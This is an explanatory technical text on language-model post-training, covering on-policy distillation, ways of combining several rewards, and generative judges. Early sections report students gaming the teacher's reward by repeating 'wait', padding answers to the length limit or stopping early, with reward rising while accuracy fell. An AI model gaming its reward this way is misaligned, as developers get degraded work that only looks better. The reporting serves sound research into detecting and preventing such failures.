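Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This holds at zero divergence, where the student would write exactly as the teacher does. It doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is correct, or that a student still far from its teacher will improve as its reward rises.

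*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a teacher can give a student a bad training signal. The teacher may give high probability to a plausible wrong answer, so training does little to discourage it. It may also give low probability to a correct answer because it would have solved the problem differently, so training suppresses a method that works.

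The teacher's confidence is a poor guide to when this will happen. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) sampled ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 programming questions and 2,400 mathematics questions. Where fewer than half of the ten were right, the most confident answer was wrong 84 per cent of the time in programming and 61 per cent in mathematics. Those figures partly reflect the selection of questions with mostly wrong answers. A stronger test is how well confidence separates questions the teacher usually gets right from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 in programming and 0.73 in mathematics.

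The student can also raise its reward by changing the text that the teacher reads. When an answer starts to repeat itself, both models predict more repetition, so they agree. In a controlled test in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), sixteen repetitions made the divergence between them 63 times smaller. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an answer that continued after reaching a valid result, repeated "wait" over and over and then became malformed, while the teacher still gave many of the tokens high probability.

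When training averages the reward over tokens, a student can also exploit the length of its answers. As with averaged step scores, harmless padding can raise a low average, because tokens that both models find equally likely earn zero instead of a penalty. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a student that padded its answers until they hit the length limit. Accuracy collapsed because the answers had no valid ending, but the average reward kept rising. With a different pair of models, the student learned to stop early, keeping a favourable opening and avoiding the harder tokens later in the answer.

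### Checking the teacher with a verifier

Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a verifier to decide which answers the teacher should score. Let L_T and L_S be the log-probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a whole answer, and A its GRPO advantage. Their method, RG-OPD, trains on the answer only if

A > 0 and L_T > L_S, or A ≤ 0 and L_T < L_S

In the three-token example, L_T − L_S is −2.92. If those tokens were the whole answer and the verifier rejected it, the program would keep the teacher's scores. If the verifier accepted it and A was positive, the program would discard the scores, because they would push the student away from a successful answer.

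A student model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of its teacher Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaged 46.9 per cent on six benchmarks with RG-OPD and 44.0 per cent with plain distillation. When answers could be eight times as long, the averages were 53.7 and 50.9 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for the untrained student. The student's score for following instructions fell with both methods, but less with RG-OPD.

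If the teacher endorses a wrong answer, the gate discards the misleading scores and the student learns nothing from that answer. *Verify Before You Distill* proposes TGOPD, which falls back on the verifier. The teacher writes three answers to each question. If at least two pass, the student learns from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, it learns from the verifier's marks through GRPO. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and instruction following, with a separate student and teacher for each field.

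| Method | 4-billion-parameter student | 35-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| RG-OPD | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| TGOPD | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers themselves | 57.6 | 64.9 |

RG-OPD's advantage held up for the smaller student but not for the larger one. The larger student's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 60.0 before training to 57.0 with RG-OPD, while TGOPD raised it from 60.0 to 64.0. Much of TGOPD's benefit came from ignoring unreliable teachers. In mathematics, the smaller student averaged 62.2 with plain distillation, 63.5 when training skipped the rejected questions, and 64.7 with the full method, which uses GRPO on them. When the smaller student learned all three fields at once, skipping worked slightly better than GRPO.

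The extra answers add little time, because the teacher's processors were otherwise idle while the student wrote. In one matched comparison, training steps took 5.9 per cent longer. However, both methods need questions that a verifier can check, so they lose one advantage of distillation, which works without a verifier.

*DiffGate* (2026) instead uses the verifier to select failed answers for the teacher to score. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) criticizes several methods that combine the verifier and the teacher for depending on fixed rules to adjust the teacher's scores based on the verdict. It distinguishes these methods from those in which a copy of the student reads the feedback and acts as the teacher.

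### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher's benchmark score poorly predicts how much its student will learn. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of two teachers. JustRL-1.5B was a version of the student trained further by reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B was larger and slightly better at mathematics, but came from the same training pipeline as the student. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to JustRL-1.5B and gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

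Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. Distillation erased almost exactly the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added. Using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher lowered the student's accuracy just as much, even though that teacher scored higher than the student did before distillation. A large model and a small one trained on the same material can evidently favour nearly the same next tokens, in which case the small one can learn little new from the large one.

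Researchers who compared successful and failed runs concluded that the teacher must have abilities that the student's own training did not provide, and must reason in a similar enough style for the student to use its scores. The overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens rose from 72 to 91 per cent in successful runs but barely changed in failed ones. Training the student first on 200,000 answers written by the teacher raised this overlap and led to better results.

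It is puzzling that the 7-billion-parameter teacher failed, because its average reward separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the successful teacher's did. The two scored 0.75 and 0.73 on the same scale from chance to perfect. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter teacher's token rewards pushed the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this.

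Scores also become less useful later in a long answer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000, they were only 2 points more accurate. Answers that long may often have contained too many mistakes for the teacher to recover, so the decline is probably less steep in general. But training also worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable, and in the longest runs the instability started at the end of the answers and spread backwards. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose work can run much longer.

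### Where to spend the verifier's marks

If the best teachers are models that have learned something new from reinforcement learning, a developer with a limited number of checkable problems has to decide which model to train on them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends training the strongest available model on these problems with sparse rewards, then using dense scores from that model to teach the smaller model what it learned.

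The paper's goal was to improve Qwen3-1.7B using about 17,000 mathematics problems. The usual approach is to train it directly with GRPO. In the paper's method, a larger model trains with GRPO first. The small model then learns to imitate the larger model's answers and finishes with on-policy distillation. Each row below the first gives the small model's accuracy after learning from a different teacher.

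| Teacher | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO on the small model) | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers | 76.9% | 22.1% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-14B after GRPO | 78.6% | 24.6% | 20.8% |

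In the fourth row, where the teacher was the same size as the student, dense scores added only 0.6 points on MATH to what GRPO had achieved directly, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gain with the 8-billion-parameter teacher must therefore come from that teacher's own reinforcement learning. Dense scores were still a good way to transfer the gain to the student. On-policy distillation without the imitation stage reached 77.6 per cent on MATH, compared with 76.0 per cent for imitating the same teacher's answers without on-policy distillation.

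In two other settings, an untrained teacher again did worst, direct GRPO came next and a GRPO-trained teacher did best. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the scores on MATH were 55.4, 59.8 and 62.1 per cent. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the scores on HumanEval, a programming test, were 87.5, 87.9 and 91.2 per cent.

Xu and colleagues present this as a rule for saving labelled problems, but training through the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times as much computation as direct GRPO. Giving direct GRPO the same amount of computation raised the small model only to 76.1 per cent on MATH, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The largest student had 8 billion parameters, and the method requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens.

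The small model can still benefit from a verifier after distillation. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher and distillation and the other half for GRPO on the student, which added 3.1 points on MATH. The final score was 78.5 per cent, slightly below the 79.3 per cent from using every problem on the teacher.

Teachers trained by reinforcement learning do not always have an advantage. *Train4Merge* (2026) also found one when combining teachers from three fields, but nrehiew did not on a task that involved fixing a bug while changing as little code as possible. A teacher fine-tuned on examples fixed 77.5 per cent of the bugs but rewrote far too much, with an average edit score of 0.450, where lower is better. Its student fixed 80.0 per cent with an edit score of 0.059, about the same as the student of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning.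 The student may already have been able to make small edits, which would leave less for a better teacher to add.

### Merging specialists into one model

Developers of open models first used on-policy distillation mainly to improve small models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this with models that also read images, after first training them to imitate a teacher's answers. More recent recipes use it to combine several specialists into one model. Each specialist trains separately, often with a verifier, and then scores the student's answers in its own field.

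The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and turns off the verifier's rewards during distillation. The student writes only one answer per prompt, which is enough because the method doesn't have to compare answers within a group. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They don't all fit on the processors at once, so the program loads the one the current prompt needs. Adding specialists doesn't add scoring, since only one teacher reads each answer.

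According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), merging specialists this way avoids most of the performance loss that comes from averaging their weights or training one model on a mixture of rewards. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which it says makes the gradient more stable. In Li and colleagues' much smaller experiments, scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 likely tokens.

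In nrehiew's reading of the published results, the final MiMo-V2-Flash, another merged model, almost always outperformed the specialists trained by reinforcement learning. It did worse than its teacher in fields where the teacher had learned from its own outputs, and on one web-browsing test where the teacher had learned from examples.

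## Should the reward be one number or several?

Developers can train several specialist models, each on its own reward, and then merge them by distillation. A model trained in a single run more often gets several rewards at once, such as for correctness, brevity and safety. The update multiplies each token's gradient by one number, so the program has to combine the rewards at some point. One number can express more goals than its critics sometimes suggest. But the usual way of combining rewards, a weighted sum, can teach a model to give up a hard objective for an easy one.

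### Can one number express any goal?

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence, including perception, language and social skills.

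Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent needs a separate reward for each objective. They argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises, and that no single number can represent certain goals, such as one that gives safety absolute priority. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change. They add that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, which act on different time scales. This argument is weaker, because how animals evolved is poor evidence of what one number can express.

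*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an essay may use British or American spelling as long as it is consistent, and the program rewards each word on its own. If all-British and all-American essays both earn the maximum, the two spellings of each word, such as "colour" and "color", must earn the same reward, so a mixed essay earns the maximum too. The paper's own example is an agent that may cross a grid in any direction as long as it never turns.

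This limit matters less for language models, because their state is all the text so far. A score for the finished essay can reflect whether the spelling is consistent.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what the hypothesis requires in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them. They prove that a reward for each step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

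| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options have a ranking, even if it is a tie | Honesty and kindness both matter, but nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A preference that runs in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with a third doesn't change their order | A limit on the average rate of harmful answers |
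| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories only scales the difference between them | Consistent spelling, with a reward for each word alone |

The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step can then be the change in the history's value, much like the progress rewards described earlier.

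The independence condition rules out a common kind of safety goal. A developer might want the most helpful policy whose harmful answers average no more than 2 per cent. Policy A scores 5 for helpfulness and is harmful 1 per cent of the time. Policy B scores 8 but is harmful 3 per cent of the time, which is over the limit, so A is better. If each is mixed half and half with a cautious policy that scores 4 and is never harmful, the mixture with A scores 4.5 and is harmful 0.5 per cent of the time, while the mixture with B scores 6 and is harmful 1.5 per cent of the time. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better. This reversal can't happen when policies are ranked by their average on a single fixed reward.

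The theorem leaves open whether people's goals meet its conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

### The balanced answer that no weighting selects

Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for accuracy and clarity. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never wins, even though neither of the others beats it on both scores. All three are on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. But the balanced answer lies below the straight line between the other two, and no choice of weights gives such a point the highest total.

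Whether this matters depends on whether the developer cares about average scores or individual answers. A policy that chooses at random between the two extreme answers averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is higher than 0.45. But each reader gets an answer that is either completely unclear or completely inaccurate.

If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the three answers get 0, 0 and 0.45, so the balanced one gets the highest reward. This reward is still a single number, so the example is evidence against weighted sums more than against scalar rewards.

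A weighted sum can also give one objective priority within a single answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on answer quality plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents, with both scores between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one. The priority doesn't hold for averages. If all answers were either fully right or fully wrong, a policy whose accuracy fell from 60 to 50 per cent would lose 0.10 in average reward, but it could gain 0.125 by raising its average search score by 0.5.

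### Scoring several attributes

Some reward models give several scores. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on them can predict all five, and a developer can give verbosity a negative weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes another model that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. Its developers added the four scores with equal weights and trained on the total with GRPO.

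Separate scores can also apply to different parts of an answer. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues split human feedback by type of error in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. One reward model scored parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Another scored each sentence for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for missing information. Training still combined the scores in a weighted sum, but a factual error lowered the reward at the sentence that contained it.

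In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the reward for image captions, though each score covers the whole caption. A language model breaks the caption into separate claims. One reward is the share of claims that are true and refer to something visible. A second is the share of a reference caption's facts that the new caption covers, and a third measures writing quality. The first two counterbalance each other, since a model can raise the first by writing less and the second by writing more.

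The results show why a narrower reward can mislead. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model before training, after training with an earlier method called CapRL, and after training with the three rewards.

| Measure | Before training | CapRL | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for answering questions | 70.0 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| Score in comparisons with other models' captions | −34.0 | −50.6 | −3.8 |
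| Average length | 131 | 403 | 175 |

CapRL's captions were the most useful for answering questions, but they tripled in length and did worse in direct comparisons. Training with several rewards gave a better balance but a lower score on one test.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the total within each group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, show that this can erase differences between groups. Suppose each question gets two rollouts, and each rollout can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, although the better rollout succeeded on one objective in the first group and on two in the second. (These figures divide by one less than the number of rollouts when averaging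 the squares. The earlier convention would give −1 and +1.)

GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / standard deviation of r₁ + (r₂ − mean of r₂) / standard deviation of r₂

In the first group, only one reward differs between the rollouts, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. In the second, both rewards differ, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then normalises across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

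Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can produce a signal when all the totals are equal, but their example doesn't show this if the rewards are weighted equally. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. These cancel, so GDPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

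GDPO distinguishes some responses with equal total rewards by giving more credit for the rarer success. The table shows a group of four responses, using the earlier convention and leaving out the batch step.

| Rollout | Correct | Short | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

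Here GDPO favours the correct answer because fewer answers are correct than short. If there were two long correct answers and only one short answer, which was wrong, GDPO would favour the short wrong one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore calls GDPO a form of implicit weighting. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also rescales each reward by its variance, with the stated aim of making all rewards contribute evenly. Even contributions are a good default only if the rewards matter equally.

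### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9 per cent with GDPO and 39.2 per cent with GRPO.

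They then trained models on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets. In the last row, an answer could earn the length point only if it was also correct.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
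| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length point only if right | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

In the first three rows, both methods made answers much shorter and less accurate, but GDPO lost less accuracy. On easier benchmarks the two were often within a point of each other. The models earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell.

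Lowering the weight of the length reward did little to change this. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Gating, which gives the length reward only when the answer is right, worked better. With gating and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate than before training, and most of its answers still fit the length limit. Gating raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, while switching from GRPO to GDPO without gating had raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

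A gate works well here because a short wrong answer has no value. The gate also removes the incentive to be brief on problems the model can't solve. Ye and colleagues' captioning method instead uses length as the gate, and withholds the writing score from captions that are much longer or shorter than the reference.

Verma tried four variants of separate normalisation, and none beat a baseline that added side rewards only when the answer was correct. The plain version, with five rewards, failed outright, which Verma attributes to diluting the correctness signal. The evidence is brief logs from one practitioner, and one of the four runs ran out of memory. Verma's explanation is plausible, though, because correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight when five rewards are weighted equally.

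### Correlated rewards and rewards already learned

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, defend an effect of GRPO that GDPO removes. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, including each reward paired with itself. When rewards rise and fall together, GRPO therefore divides by a larger number and makes a smaller update. This can be useful because related rewards may count the same improvement several times. For example, a program that passes its tests must also have compiled and run, and may earn points for all three.

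Hu and colleagues' complaint is that the reward with the largest scale dominates the division. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance, although it is only weakly related to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

A = (total reward − group mean) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

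In the two-rollout example, the group with totals of 0 and 1 has one varying reward, so the sum is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. The group with totals of 0 and 2 has two perfectly correlated rewards, so the sum is 4 and the advantages are again −0.5 and +0.5. CorrGRPO therefore gives both groups the same advantages, which GDPO was designed to prevent. GDPO treats success on two correlated objectives as more evidence of a good answer than success on one, while CorrGRPO treats it as the same evidence counted twice.

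Hu and colleagues tested this on programming with seven rewards. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 24.1 per cent of 228 unseen LeetCode problems with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2 per cent with GDPO, 15.8 per cent with GRPO and 14.9 per cent before training. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 51.5 per cent with CorrGRPO, 48.9 per cent with GDPO, 47.3 per cent with GRPO and 47.6 per cent before training. For the three smaller models, CorrGRPO's average was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than GRPO's.

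Part of CorrGRPO's gain may come from not dividing by the standard deviation, rather than from using correlations. If only one reward varies, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1, so the method is the same as GRPO without that division. The main programming comparison doesn't include this simpler method. The formula also has a weakness when two rewards of different sizes always move in opposite directions. Their correlations then sum to zero, and only a tiny constant in the denominator keeps the advantage finite.

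Dropping the division gives advantages of ±0.5 and ±1 in the two-rollout example, so it keeps the two groups apart without GDPO. It also avoids enlarging tiny differences in score, which *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows can make updates noisier. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model trained with GRPO without the division gave no answers in the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When rollouts differed only in format, the division would have enlarged that difference. Without it, the format signal was probably too small relative to the correctness signal for the model to learn the format.

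*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right weights change during training, because models learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every rollout earns the same score on an objective, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, but GDPO still scales them up. In one of the paper's examples, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward the model is still learning.

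SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation across the batch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The table gives overall accuracy on a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

The improvements are one point or less. Plain GDPO did worse than GRPO on the larger model, the opposite of what Liu et al. found. He et al. averaged their results over four evaluations, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

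SAW could also pose a safety risk. A pass-or-fail reward that rollouts earn 99 per cent of the time has a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 1 for a reward they earn half the time. The first would get about 9 per cent of the weight, even if its rare failures mattered most. A developer can offset this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but would have to know in advance that this was necessary.

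### Setting limits instead of weights

Developers often know what failure rate they can accept, but not what weight would achieve it. Constrained training lets them specify the rate. For each constraint, the program keeps a multiplier λ and maximises

reward − Σ λₖ · (violation rateₖ − permitted rateₖ)

The penalty weight λ rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when the policy stays within it, shifting the update toward the main reward. Each update still uses one number per rollout, but the balance between reward and penalty in that number changes during training, so training can optimize for a goal that no fixed reward could capture.

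Girgis and colleagues show that GRPO interferes with the multipliers on reward components when it normalises the total reward. A component's effective weight becomes its multiplier, λ, times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose rollouts violate a rule 2 per cent of the time and solve the task half the time. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, so with equal multipliers the rule gets only 28 per cent as much weight as the task. Raising one multiplier also changes the total's standard deviation, so it changes every other component's effective weight. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component first, as GDPO does, and then apply the multipliers. In a grid world, a driving simulation and mathematics, this kept policies closer to their limits without lowering task performance.

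*Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses the same approach for reasoning about images. It notes that separate normalisation with fixed weights leads to one point on the trade-off curve, which is not guaranteed to meet the required thresholds.

### Leaving the choice until after training

A single compromise may not suit every user. A developer can train one model per reward, then average their weights in whatever proportions a user prefers. Changing the balance then takes little compute, but averaged models can lose performance, as DeepSeek found when it compared ways of merging specialists.

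Another option is to put the weights in the prompt, vary them during training and use them to compute each rollout's reward. One model then learns a range of trade-offs, and the user chooses among them when asking a question. This provides some of the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues wanted. But if the reward for each prompt is still a weighted sum, no choice of weights will favour the balanced answer with scores of 0.45.

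### What the sum conceals

Once the weights on the separate scores are fixed, adding up their whole-answer advantages loses nothing the policy gradient could have used, because multiplying a token's gradient by each advantage and adding the results is the same as multiplying it by their sum. Separate scores are useful before they are added, because the program can normalise them, gate them, adjust their weights or apply them to different tokens.

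Adding the raw rewards first removes those options. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a given set of competing rollouts, GRPO's advantage then depends only on a rollout's total. A caption with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.3 gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. The total can also rise while an important component falls.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a rule for when this happens. For a small update of size η,

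change in objective m ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

where s is the combined score and the covariance is over the policy's current answers. An objective improves if answers that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and right, and the other half are short and wrong. The right answers score 1 for accuracy, 0 for brevity and 0.5 for clarity, for a total of 1.5. The wrong answers score 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. The covariance between accuracy and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1.5 − 2) = −0.125, so training on the total makes the model less accurate. A weight above 1.5 on accuracy would reverse this, but the weight needed can change as the model changes.

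Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Five combined the scores, and four computed a separate gradient for each objective and combined those. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity but hurt accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. Combining gradients instead of scores was therefore not enough to protect accuracy, the hardest of the three objectives.

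COVER raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the clipped advantage falls below a target. On 500 problems from MATH, it ended with 43.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.8 per cent for fixed weights. Accuracy still fell 10 points from its peak with COVER, compared with 15 with fixed weights.

The starting model mattered at least as much. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same training procedure, eight of the ten methods, including COVER, improved all three objectives. One possible reason, based on Lu and Jiang's theory, is that training can stall at solutions that favour the easy objectives when the starting model gives the best answer too little probability.

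## What changes when the reward model writes out its judgment?

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model, often called a judge, writes an assessment, usually with reasons, and ends with a verdict such as "8", "Yes" or "Response A". A judge can weigh several criteria at once and apply new ones that a developer adds to its prompt. The policy update still requires a number, so the training program must derive one from the text.

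Judges are often better than scalar models at picking the better of two answers. There is less evidence that training with them produces better policies, and much of that evidence comes from tests scored by another language model.

### Extracting a number

The simplest method is to ask for a score and use it as the reward. Whole-number scores produce many ties, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the expected score instead:

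s = Σ x · p(x), summed over the scores x from 0 to 9

The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by p(x), the probability that the judge gives to score x. If the judge gives 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reward is 7.2. Two answers with the same most likely score can therefore get different rewards.

For a yes-or-no question, the reward can be log P(Yes) − log P(No). This is 0 when the two are equally likely, 2.2 when "Yes" has a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds slightly more reward than going from 0.5 to 0.9, and the answers that the judge is nearly sure about have the most influence on training.

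These probabilities are less informative when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the last token. Suppose the reasoning leads to answer A in 70 per cent of attempts. In any one attempt, the final token may give a probability close to 1 to whichever answer the reasoning reached, so A's reward is near 1 or near 0 instead of 0.7. Averaging eight sampled judgments estimates the 0.7 with a standard error of 0.16, but takes eight times the computation.

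A judge can also compare two answers directly. It then doesn't need a consistent scale, but the order of the answers affects its judgment. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, found that one published judge was right 77.1 per cent of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1 per cent when it came second. Asking in both orders exposes this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

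### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Judging can be a task with a checkable answer. The developer collects pairs of answers with known preferences, the judge writes several assessments of each pair, and a program rewards the assessments that end in the right verdict. GRPO then updates the judge like any other policy. RM-R1 (2025) was trained this way. Both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM (2025) first write criteria for the question and then grade the answers against them. According to *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), J1 (2025) turns prompts with and without checkable answers into judgment tasks with known verdicts.

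For judges that give scores, Liu and colleagues use a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the score from a stronger model. A judge that gives 5 when the stronger model gave 7 gets a reward of about 0.95.

Developers often add a bonus for reaching the same verdict whichever order the two responses are shown in, but GRPO can cancel it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), either every right verdict in a group earned the bonus, which raised its reward from 1 to 2, or none did. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancelled the increase.

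A more serious problem is that a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. In mathematics, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because they are much harder to guess. The figures for judges may be somewhat too high, since a valid point that no annotator mentioned could count as a flaw.

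Their method, RM-NLHF, adds to the reward when the critique is sound:

- a wrong verdict earns 0
- a right verdict earns 1
- a right verdict whose main points match the human critique earns 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1

Another language model extracts the main points of the reward model's critique and a human critique, then measures their overlap. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini was right 86 per cent of the time with this method and 49 per cent of the time when it judged the critiques without a human one for comparison.

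Human critiques are expensive, so a second reward model learns from the examples that have them and predicts the bonus for the rest. It has to keep learning during training because the judge's critiques change. Giving the bonus only to examples with human critiques, and using right-or-wrong rewards alone for the others, worked worse than giving no bonus.

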